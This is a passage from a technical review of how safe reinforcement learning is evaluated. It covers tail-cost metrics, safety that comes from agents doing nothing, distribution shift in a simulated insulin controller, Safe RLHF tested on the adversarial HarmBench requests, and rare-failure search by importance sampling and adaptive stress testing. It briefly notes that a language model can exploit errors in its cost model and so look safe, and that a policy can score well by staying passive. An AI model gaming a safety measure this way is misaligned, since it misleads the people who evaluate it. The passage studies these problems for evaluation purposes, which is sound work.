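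This success did not depend on a tail constraint. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only mean cost was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it had a higher return than the full method (1,246 against 877). Training with a lower budget also worked in tests with one seed. With a training budget of 5, PPO with a multiplier had a return of 1,319 and a tail cost of zero on Hopper.

A lower budget can be enough because the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean. Any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less is therefore tail-safe for a budget of 25. A running robot can get its mean that low by staying just under the speed limit, while still earning most of the reward.

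According to Tetteh and Fleming, a method can control the tail when safe episodes are common and have high returns. In a larger test of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return.

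This explanation nearly restates the result, since a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe will usually have a safe tail. It is less useful for understanding why some tasks allow such policies. To investigate this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
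| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

Tail cost generally rose with the number of hazards, but the result with two hazards doesn't fit this pattern. The robot in that test earned no reward and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes. The other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116.

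The policy with one hazard is more interesting because it did its task well. Its ten episodes over budget had an average cost of 41. Tetteh and Fleming do not give its mean cost over all 100 episodes, but that mean could exceed 25 only if the other 90 episodes averaged more than 23. The policy was therefore probably safe on average, despite the ten episodes over budget.

### How far the negative result goes

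At least one method controlled the tail on every running task, but none did on any navigation task. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of task type from the effect of how costs arise. Most results also use only three seeds, some use one or two, and each policy's tail cost is an average of ten episodes. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge these limits. They also set OQ-SAC's multiplier separately for each task, so the method's results depend partly on that choice.

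Other work suggests that the navigation result reflects the methods more than the tasks. On CarGoal1, the policies that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained to limit the excess over a fixed budget were almost tail-safe and still earned a good return. Yang and colleagues' method, which uses a second policy that seeks violations, also earned a good return on the Point robot's goal task. Its mean cost was so low that, by the bound above, the tail cost would be below 1. The tasks and training settings differ, and Tetteh and Fleming tested neither method, so a common test would be more informative than this comparison. Still, it is hard to conclude from 38 single-seed runs that navigation robots must choose between a safe tail and a useful return.

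### Catastrophes in simulated traffic

Another way to measure bad episodes is to count those whose cost exceeds a high threshold. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses this measure in the driving simulator MetaDrive and defines a catastrophe as an episode whose cost is more than four times the budget of 25.

One experiment compared PPO with a multiplier to a version that added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The bonus was higher when the scene resembled descriptions such as a car keeping to its lane. Traffic density and map size both increased across the three settings. The table gives results from 50 test episodes per run.

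| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophes without the bonus | Catastrophes with the bonus | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

These failures are not rare, and the mean cost was enough to identify nearly all of these policies, since it was over budget for 35 of the 36 trained. The remaining policy, trained without the bonus on the medium setting, had a mean cost of 17, which was within budget, but three of its 50 episodes were catastrophes.

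The bonus appeared to help only in the hard setting. When Tetteh and Fleming trained five more policies in that setting with the same method, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%. This 8.2-point difference is not much smaller than the 12.2-point improvement they were trying to measure.

Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the improvement may also have come partly from cars that hardly drove. On the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. These episodes were concentrated in two training runs.

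We can estimate how large that part could be by leaving out the passive episodes. The catastrophe rates then become 33.3% without the bonus and 27.2% with it, so the improvement shrinks from 12.2 points to about 6. This estimate is rough because the passive cars might have met easier or harder traffic than the others if they had driven. The bonus may also have encouraged passivity, since a stationary car in a clear lane could collect it, and it was worth up to about 62 points per episode on one hard-setting run.

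### Safety that comes from doing nothing

A test that reports only cost will rank a policy that does nothing above policies that do the task but incur some cost. A training method that merely makes robots less active will therefore look like one that makes them safe. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, for example, a cautious agent took neither path to the goal. In the *BCPPO* experiments, the Gaussian version of WCSAC had the lowest tail cost on the goal task, but its average return was −0.01.

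Comparing returns exposes this kind of failure, so Tetteh and Fleming ask in their October preprint whether a method can make the tail safe at "held return", meaning without losing much return compared with a less safe policy. By that standard, lower cost is an improvement only if the robot still does its job.

However, return is a poor check if it measures something other than the task. On MetaDrive, a policy's mean cost almost perfectly predicted its mean return (correlation −0.995). On the hard setting, mean return was −653 without the bonus and −468 with it. A car that stays put scores about zero, which is higher than both, so the rise in return doesn't prove that the cars drove better.

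Bonuses can also distort the return by inflating it. In the same study, a race car trained with a CLIP bonus had a return of about 63.9 in its training log, of which 63.6 was the bonus. Tetteh and Fleming also measured distance travelled on this task, testing 20 policies for 50 episodes each. No car completed the first of the seven stages. Across the averages for six methods, the correlation between cost and distance was 0.98. The car trained by ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, went furthest and had a mean cost of 342, while the car with the lowest cost, 16, went less than half as far.

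Distance does not fully explain the differences in cost. The correlation between the two depends mostly on the two methods whose cars travelled furthest. The other four methods had similar distances, but the highest mean cost among them was 2.5 times the lowest. Still, a low cost is weak evidence of careful driving when no car gets round the track.

Other researchers check whether the agent is active as well as safe. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports a safe goal rate, which credits an agent only for reaching the goal safely. This measure needs care when the hazards change between tests, because even a perfect agent scores zero if they block every path. *RLVP* (2026) counts productive actions as well as harmful ones. In one experiment, penalties cut harmful actions to about a sixth while the agent took about three times as many productive actions,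 so it had not just stopped acting. However, its success rate was low with or without the penalties, so the extra activity had not yet led to more completed tasks.

### What 100 episodes can reveal

Computing the CVaR from the same 100 episodes as the mean would have exposed the CPO policies on PointGoal1 at no extra cost.

Measuring a policy's worst test episodes reveals much less about rare failures than about common ones. All 300 of OQ-SAC's test episodes on HalfCheetah, 100 for each of three policies, had zero cost. But if each policy failed in one of every 10,000 episodes, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing no failures in the test.

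These experiments also do not test unfamiliar conditions. The navigation layouts were new, but they came from the same generator as the training layouts. In MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming requested scenarios numbered from 10,000 upwards, which seemed to fall outside the training pool of 10,000. The software wrapped those numbers round to the start of the pool, so the cars were tested on scenarios they might already have driven.

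## Experiments that change the conditions after training

Experimenters test how a policy performs in unfamiliar conditions by training it under one set of conditions, changing something, and comparing its return and violations before and after. The change may affect how a robot moves, where the hazards are, the sensor readings or, in medicine, who the patient is.

The meaning of a test result depends on how far the new conditions are from the training conditions. Suppose a robot trains with hazards 1, 2, 3 and 5 metres from its starting point. A hazard at 4 metres is new but lies between familiar cases, and a neural network can often handle it by interpolating from what it learned about nearer and farther hazards. A hazard at 8 metres is outside the training range, so the network has to extrapolate, and there is no general reason to expect that to work. Papers may call both cases "unseen".

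### A diabetes controller and new patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated people with diabetes to test whether safety achieved in training carries over to other patients. Their simulator models digestion, glucose and insulin with differential equations in 18 variables. It builds on a family of simulators that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for simulated trials.

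Every five simulated minutes, the policy reads 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It can then recommend insulin, food, both or neither. It cannot observe how strongly the patient responds to insulin or how quickly they absorb food.

The 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each combination of age group and condition, Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms on a single patient and tested the policies on the other nine patients in the group. They used three random seeds and trained each policy for five million steps, or about 47 simulated years with the same patient.

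The main measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The other is a risk index, which averages the following quantity over time, for glucose level $G$:

$$r = 10\,\bigl[1.509\,\bigl((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\bigr)\bigr]^2$$

This is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either end of the range. It rises faster on the low side, reaching 22 at 50 mg/dL but only 12 at 200.

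In the table, PPO, TRPO and RCPO use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost, and CUP and PCPO are projection methods.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patients | New patients | Risk index: training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
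| PPO | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO failed even on the patients it trained on. With the other seven algorithms, time in the safe range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for new patients than for the training patients, a difference of two to three hours a day. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety limits. The seven algorithms met both limits on the training patients but neither on the new patients.

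The table reports clinical measures rather than the cost that was limited during training, so it does not show how often the policies exceeded the cost limit. The experiment also includes no policies trained on the new patients, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop occurs because these patients are unfamiliar and how much because they are harder to treat.

Training on one patient is also a severe test, because the hidden traits never vary during training and the policy has no range of values to interpolate between. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because patient data are scarce in practice. A policy trained on several patients might lose less, but they did not test one.

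### Forecasting glucose before each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield to the trained policies without changing the policies themselves. This shield checks actions with a learned forecast, while the shields described earlier use a formal model. The forecasting network combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighting each according to the patient's recent data.

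At each step, the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of that action's probability and rescales the probabilities. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of the action by about 148, so a probability of 50% drops to 0.7% rather than to zero.

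When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield promotes a rescue snack and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it makes no forecasts because small forecasting errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.

The next table shows how much the shield increased time in range, in percentage points. The averages cover all eight algorithms.

| Condition | Average gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
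|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 | −0.2 (CUP) | 8.1 (PPO) |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 | 2.0 (PCPO) | 14.2 (PPO) |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 | 0.7 (TRPO) | 11.8 (CRPO) |

The gains of 13 to 14 points highlighted in the paper's abstract apply only to CPO and PPO on type 2 diabetes with a pump. In that condition, CPO with the shield kept glucose in range 95% of the time. Much better control was therefore possible, which suggests that the earlier drop was not just due to harder patients.

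In new patients with type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues also compared the predictive shield with fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps. The rules block insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, require a snack below 70, and may require insulin above 250.

| Policy | Protection | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
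| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO | Predictive shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The predictive shield had the better risk index and time in range in both cases. But the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events with all eight algorithms, and low glucose is the more immediate danger. Someone who cared mainly about preventing lows could reasonably prefer the fixed rules, despite the extra highs. In type 1 diabetes, predictive shielding reduced lows for every algorithm, but highs rose slightly for four of the eight, contrary to the paper's claim that it consistently reduced both.

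An action that passes the shield's check provably keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with probability at least $1-\alpha$, if the probability that the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most $\alpha$. This is a demanding condition. The average forecast error was only 2.8 mg/dL in the main forecasting test, but in a separate test on unseen patients it ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, three times the margin. The forecaster therefore also seems to have a distribution-shift problem.

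Kwon and colleagues call for wider stress tests that include noise and rare events. The simulator already adds sensor noise and errors in meal size, but it adds them during training too. Its patients follow every recommendation that the simulator's safety rules allow, and the policy always receives the time of the next scheduled meal. An unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

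The tests could also miss rare kinds of patient. If one patient in 20 had an unusual trait that made the controller dangerous, a random group of nine would have a 63% chance of including no such patient. Even if the group did include one, the published averages could hide that patient's result.

### Disturbed observations

An experimenter can also change what the policy observes without changing the environment. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Zuxin Liu and others made small, deliberately chosen changes to the observations of trained agents. One attack was designed to raise cost and another to raise reward. The reward attack also caused violations, and it was harder to notice because the agent's return stayed high.

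For example, the best policy within the budget of 25 for the robot at the fork takes the fast and slow routes equally often, for an expected return of 7. If a disturbance raises the expected return above 7, the robot must be taking the fast route more than half the time, so its expected cost must exceed 25. A tester who measured only the return would think the robot had improved.

An attacker chooses these disturbances by searching for the most harmful change. They show that an observation close to the true one can cause a failure, but ordinary sensor noise may rarely produce that observation.

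### New speeds and relocated obstacles

Most of the policies discussed so far cannot learn after training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can adapt to a new task while their network weights stay fixed. The network receives as extra input a record of the agent's earlier episodes, including rewards and costs. An agent that hit an obstacle in the first episode can use this record to avoid it in the second.

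Moeini and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation. For two simulated running robots, they varied the target speed between 0.5 and 1.0 times a standard value and held back some of these speeds for testing. They regard this interpolation test as the easier one because the new speeds come from the same range as the training speeds.

The harder test changes the positions of the obstacles and the goal. One task uses a nine-by-nine grid with, for example, 25 obstacles. The agent starts in the centre and perceives only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, at a cost of 1. During training, the probability that a cell contains an obstacle is proportional to $e^{-\alpha r}$, where $r$ is the cell's distance from the centre. During testing, it is proportional to $e^{\alpha r}$, so most obstacles are near the edge.

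If $\alpha$ were 1, a cell four steps from the centre would be about 55 times less likely than the centre cell to have an obstacle in training, and about 55 times more likely in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. At any finite $\alpha$ the distributions overlap, so the test layouts can occur in training but may be extremely rare.

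The SCARED algorithm limits the expected cost of every episode in a sequence. Its multiplier responds to the episode with the largest expected excess, so safe later episodes cannot make up for an unsafe first one. The policy also receives the remaining budget as an input, so the user can choose a stricter or looser limit at test time.

On all the tasks, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as it gained experience, and nearly all episodes stayed within the chosen budget. A network trained to imitate the learning histories of PPO with a multiplier did fairly well on the grid but worse on the simulated robots. SafeMeta, which updates its weights during testing, achieved higher returns on the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations.

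These results are encouraging because the obstacles were in places where they had seldom been in training. However, the obstacles still behaved in the same way, and each contact still had a cost of only 1. An agent can learn safely by hitting obstacles only if the first few hits are harmless. If one of the obstacles were the top of a staircase, the agent would have a record of the danger only after it had fallen.

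A theorem about SCARED shows that its idealised updates converge only to policies that satisfy every cost limit and have the highest possible return. But those updates can be made only on the training tasks, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will stay within those limits when someone moves the obstacles.

### Language models and unfamiliar harmful requests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on human preferences, often uses a single reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and others introduced in 2023, separates the two and applies the same constrained approach to language models. One network learns a reward from judgements about which of two responses is more helpful, and another learns a cost from judgements about which is more harmful. The language model is the policy, the user's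 prompt is the state, and the response is the action. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

As in robotics, a limit on expected cost can still allow a rare disaster. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's responses and those of the starting model, then compares them position by position:

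$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\; Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\bigr)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ when costs are ranked from lowest to highest, and $\kappa$ is the improvement the designer requires. The weight $w(q)$ sets how much each position matters. It can be the same for every position, while a CVaR version counts only the worst tenth.

The formula counts only reductions in cost, not increases. Suppose every response from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new model's responses have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and 200 in the rest (costs here are learned scores and can be negative). With equal weights, the improvement is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, which satisfies the requirement of 10 used in the experiments. Yet the mean cost has risen from 0 to 2, and the cost of the worst tenth of responses has risen from 0 to 200. Chittepu and colleagues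 acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk depends on how much costs increase elsewhere, and say that this increase typically approaches zero by the end of training.

They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven choices of weights and three random seeds for each. Prompts and preferences came from the BeaverTails dataset. They tested the model under new conditions using HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests for harmful content not used in training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which response in each pair was less harmful.

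The table compares each version with Safe RLHF. The second column shows the share of weight on the worst tenth of responses, calculated from the weight formulas. The third shows the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that the trained cost model classified as safe. That share was 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model.

| Weights | Weight on worst tenth | Safe on BeaverTails | HarmBench: wins | Ties | Losses |
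|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Wang | 14% | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Linear | 19% | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Power | 27% | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Around the 90% quantile | About 40% | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |

Five of the seven versions won more often than they lost, but most margins were small compared with the variation between seeds. The power version had the clearest advantage, at 9.7 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 points for wins and 2.7 for losses. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth gave a margin of 3.7 points, so the results did not improve steadily as the weight on the tail increased.

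All versions, including Safe RLHF, beat the starting model in at least 67% of comparisons. Both kinds of safety training therefore carried over to HarmBench to some extent, and the choice between mean cost and tail cost mattered much less than having safety training at all.

The win rates are relative, so they do not show how many responses were harmful. Two dangerous responses can produce a tie, or a win for the slightly less dangerous one. A narrow win also counts as much as a refusal's win over a disastrous response, although RAD's purpose is to prevent disasters.

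The judge may also make mistakes, and Chittepu and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human ones. Because every HarmBench prompt asks for something harmful, a model that refused every request would score very well. On BeaverTails, where they measured helpfulness with the trained reward model, the CVaR, linear and 90%-quantile versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF. The cost model that produced the BeaverTails safety scores also guided training, so a response that exploits an error in that model will look safe in both training and evaluation.

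### How much a chosen shift can reveal

Another million simulated days with the original patients would not have revealed the drop of roughly ten points on new patients. But an experiment like this measures only how often the system fails under the new conditions, and the failure rate in use also depends on how often those conditions occur. For example, a robot might fail in 0.1% of ordinary episodes and 40% of those on wet floors. Its overall failure rate would be 0.14% if one floor in 1,000 were wet and 4.1% if one in ten were.

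This matters less for the diabetes controller. Anyone who trains it on one patient and gives it to others will encounter the shift every time, so the drop roughly predicts what would happen in ordinary use, provided that the virtual patients resemble real ones. It matters more for HarmBench, because all its prompts are harmful requests, which most users of a language model rarely make.

The experimenter also chooses which conditions to change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, notes that a simulated evaluation is informative only if it covers the conditions in which the system will operate. A good result under one change is little evidence of how the system will perform under another. SCARED's tests, for example, covered new positions for obstacles, but not obstacles that move or do more damage.

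A more extreme shift produces more failures, but these may be weaker evidence about the policy. If the obstacles leave no safe path to the goal, every policy must either break the constraint or fail at its task. Training a second policy under the new conditions would help to show whether the conditions or the first policy's training caused the failures. If the second policy also fails, the conditions may be too hard for any policy. If it succeeds, the first policy failed because of what its training left out.

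## Methods that search for rare failures and estimate their probability

A policy can also fail under the conditions it trained in, but so rarely that random testing misses the failure. A tester who can predict which situations are dangerous can run more episodes in them. This finds failures much sooner, and correcting the results for the extra sampling gives the failure rate under the original conditions.

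### A robot that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated humanoid robot that learns to stand. Each episode starts from a different standing pose, and the robot fails if its head drops below 70 centimetres. They trained five agents, each for somewhat under 300,000 episodes. After training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

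The zero-failure bound implies that a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing that agent fall at least once, which is more episodes than it was trained on. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would probably conclude that it never falls.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. After a random test of about 500,000 episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the test could not rank them. Reliability went up and down during training, so picking the latest version would not have solved the problem.

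### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Their remedy is to train a neural network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, since even 300,000 episodes would include only about three falls. They therefore use records of earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often and whose falls were already recorded during training.

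The network therefore learns from the last 200,000 training episodes. Its inputs are the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. The tester then sets the last two inputs to match the final agent. This only works if the final agent falls from roughly the same poses as earlier versions did, but less often. The predictions only need to rank the poses correctly, so it doesn't matter if they are ten times too high for every pose.

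To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. For the median agent, this took 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the network.

### From selected tests to a failure rate

The tester now knows that the robot can fall, but not how often it would fall from randomly chosen poses. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of pose $x$ in the simulator, and let $f(x)$ now be the true chance of a fall from that pose. The failure rate is

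$$r = \int p(x)\,f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose the tester draws $n$ poses from some other density $q$ and records $C_i = 1$ if the robot falls in episode $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Importance sampling, which Frank, Mannor and Precup used to make rare events common in training, gives each fall the weight $p/q$:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_i)}{q(X_i)}\,C_i$$

The expected value of each term is $\int q \cdot \frac{p}{q} \cdot f\,dx = \int p f\,dx = r$, so the estimate is right on average for any $q$ that is positive wherever a failure is possible. The choice of $q$ affects only the variance. Since $C_i$ is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the variance is

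$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\int \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx - r^2\right)$$

The best $q$ makes this integral as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left(\int p\sqrt{f}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{p\sqrt{f}}{\sqrt{q}}\,\sqrt{q}\,dx\right)^2 \le \int \frac{p^2 f}{q}\,dx \,\cdot \int q\,dx$$

The last integral is 1 because $q$ is a probability density. The left-hand side doesn't contain $q$, so it is a lower bound on the variance integral for every choice of $q$. The integral reaches this bound when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$.

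Suppose 1% of poses are awkward and lead to a fall one time in 100, while the other 99% lead to a fall one time in a million. The failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all falls start from awkward poses. The square roots of the two risks are 0.1 and 0.001. Multiplying each by its share of poses gives 0.001 and 0.00099, so the best test takes about half of its poses from each type.

A fall from an awkward pose then has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and a fall from an ordinary pose has a weight of about 2. In 10,000 episodes the tester should see about 50 falls from awkward poses, which give an estimated fall probability of $50 \times 0.02 / 10{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. A random test of the same length would contain about one fall. The estimate's variance is about 25 times smaller than in the random test, so the tester needs about 25 times fewer episodes for the same precision.

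Choosing poses in proportion to $pf$, so that each pose's share of the test matches its share of falls, is no more precise than random testing. Substituting $q = pf/r$ into the variance formula makes the integral equal to $r$, its value for random testing. About 99% of the test would use awkward poses, and a fall from an ordinary pose would have a weight of about 100. Almost every test of 10,000 episodes would contain no such fall and give a good estimate, about 1% too low. About one such test in 10,000 would contain one, making the estimate roughly 100 times too high. The square root avoids this by keeping enough of the test on ordinary poses.

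Choosing the poses can't help much if failures are spread widely across them. If ordinary poses caused half of all falls, even the best choice of $q$ could only halve the length of the test.

Uesato and colleagues draw a pose from the simulator, keep it with probability $\sqrt{f}$, using the network's prediction for $f$, and otherwise draw again. To get an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 on the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 on a simulated racing car. They had measured the humanoid's true rate separately with 20 million random episodes. The gain is much smaller than in the search for a single fall because an estimate has to cover every kind of pose that leads to a fall, not only the most dangerous one. The method could still rank the 50 saved versions, and the one it picked was more than three times as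 reliable as those picked by random testing.

### Controlling chance at every step

Even the riskiest starting poses led to a fall only about once in 33 episodes, so falls depended heavily on what happened later in the episode. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore controls the simulator's random events throughout the episode. In one of its tasks, a car turns left across the path of another car. A second learned policy, the adversary, drives the other car and tries to cause a crash.

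Let $v(s)$ be the probability of a crash from state $s$, with $v = 1$ once a crash has happened. If other drivers normally choose action $b$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$, the ideal adversary chooses it with probability

$$\pi^*(b \mid s) = \pi(b \mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The weight for the step is $\pi/\pi^* = v(s)/v(s')$. Multiplying the weights along an episode cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves $v(s_0)/1$. Every episode therefore ends in a crash, and its total weight is exactly the crash probability from the starting state. One episode would give a perfect answer. There is no square root here because the policy under test is deterministic and the adversary controls all the remaining chance.

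The tester does not know $v$ in advance, since the test is meant to estimate it. The algorithm, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, therefore starts with a rough guess and improves both its estimate of $v$ and the adversary as it collects more episodes.

In the harder version of the left-turn task, a crash normally occurs about 1.7 times in a million episodes, so random testing needs 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. With the adversary, 75% of episodes ended in a crash, and Xu and colleagues report that the estimate of the crash probability converged after about 1,000 episodes. They got the first crashes by starting the adversary with more variable driving than normal.

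"Convergence" overstates the result. Over five runs, the average estimate was about 2.8 crashes per million, and the standard deviation was 2.9, larger than the true rate. Always estimating zero would have given a lower average squared error, but that would be a dangerous answer, and an estimate of a few crashes per million at least has the right order of magnitude. In a lunar-landing task where the policy fails about once in 770 episodes, random testing gave less variable estimates than the adversary, so the adversarial method seems worth its complexity only for much rarer failures.

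In the left-turn task, an older technique called the cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often than the new algorithm, yet it estimated a crash rate of practically zero in all five runs. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. A method can therefore find many failures and give consistent estimates across runs while still badly underestimating the risk.

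### Searching for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to fix a system may find a realistic example of a failure more useful than a failure rate. The engineer also needs to know which failures are likely, since almost any car will crash if an oncoming car swerves into its lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

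The learning agent chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other aircraft. It receives

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ measures how far the system was from failing, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The distance $d$ lets the agent learn from near misses before it has found its first failure. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so the agent prefers the sequence with the highest overall probability. If one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100 is enough to cause a failure, the agent will prefer it to two disturbances of 1 in 20 each, whose joint probability is 1 in 400.

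Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and replayed a list of seeds whenever it needed to return to an earlier situation. They looked for near mid-air collisions between two or three aircraft, and for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. The ACAS X developers received the findings while they were still working on the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the approach to self-driving cars, and reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the original tree search did, and did so more efficiently.

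The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure rate. If 10,000 different failure sequences each have a probability of about 1 in 10 million, the system fails about once in 1,000 episodes.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

An average driver in the United States crashes about once in 500,000 miles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) estimates the crash rate of automated vehicles by changing how the surrounding cars drive. Most of the time, these cars follow a model of normal traffic built from recorded driving data. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The method then weights each crash by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic.

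Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train this network because nearly all driving is uneventful. "Dense" reinforcement learning drops every state in which a crash is not realistically possible within, for example, the next second, and joins the remaining states together. Feng and colleagues tested this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The dense method removed 99.3% of the steps and the network learned the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the full data.

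In one simulated test, the automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal traffic and about once in 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating the crash rate with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% takes about 30 crashes in random testing, or 190 million drives. With the altered traffic, it took 91,000 drives. On highway routes of up to 25 kilometres with two or three lanes, the altered traffic reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 900 to 2,300.

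They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. On the highway track, 156 drives were enough to reach the same precision.

| System | Goal | Random episodes | Selected or altered episodes | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
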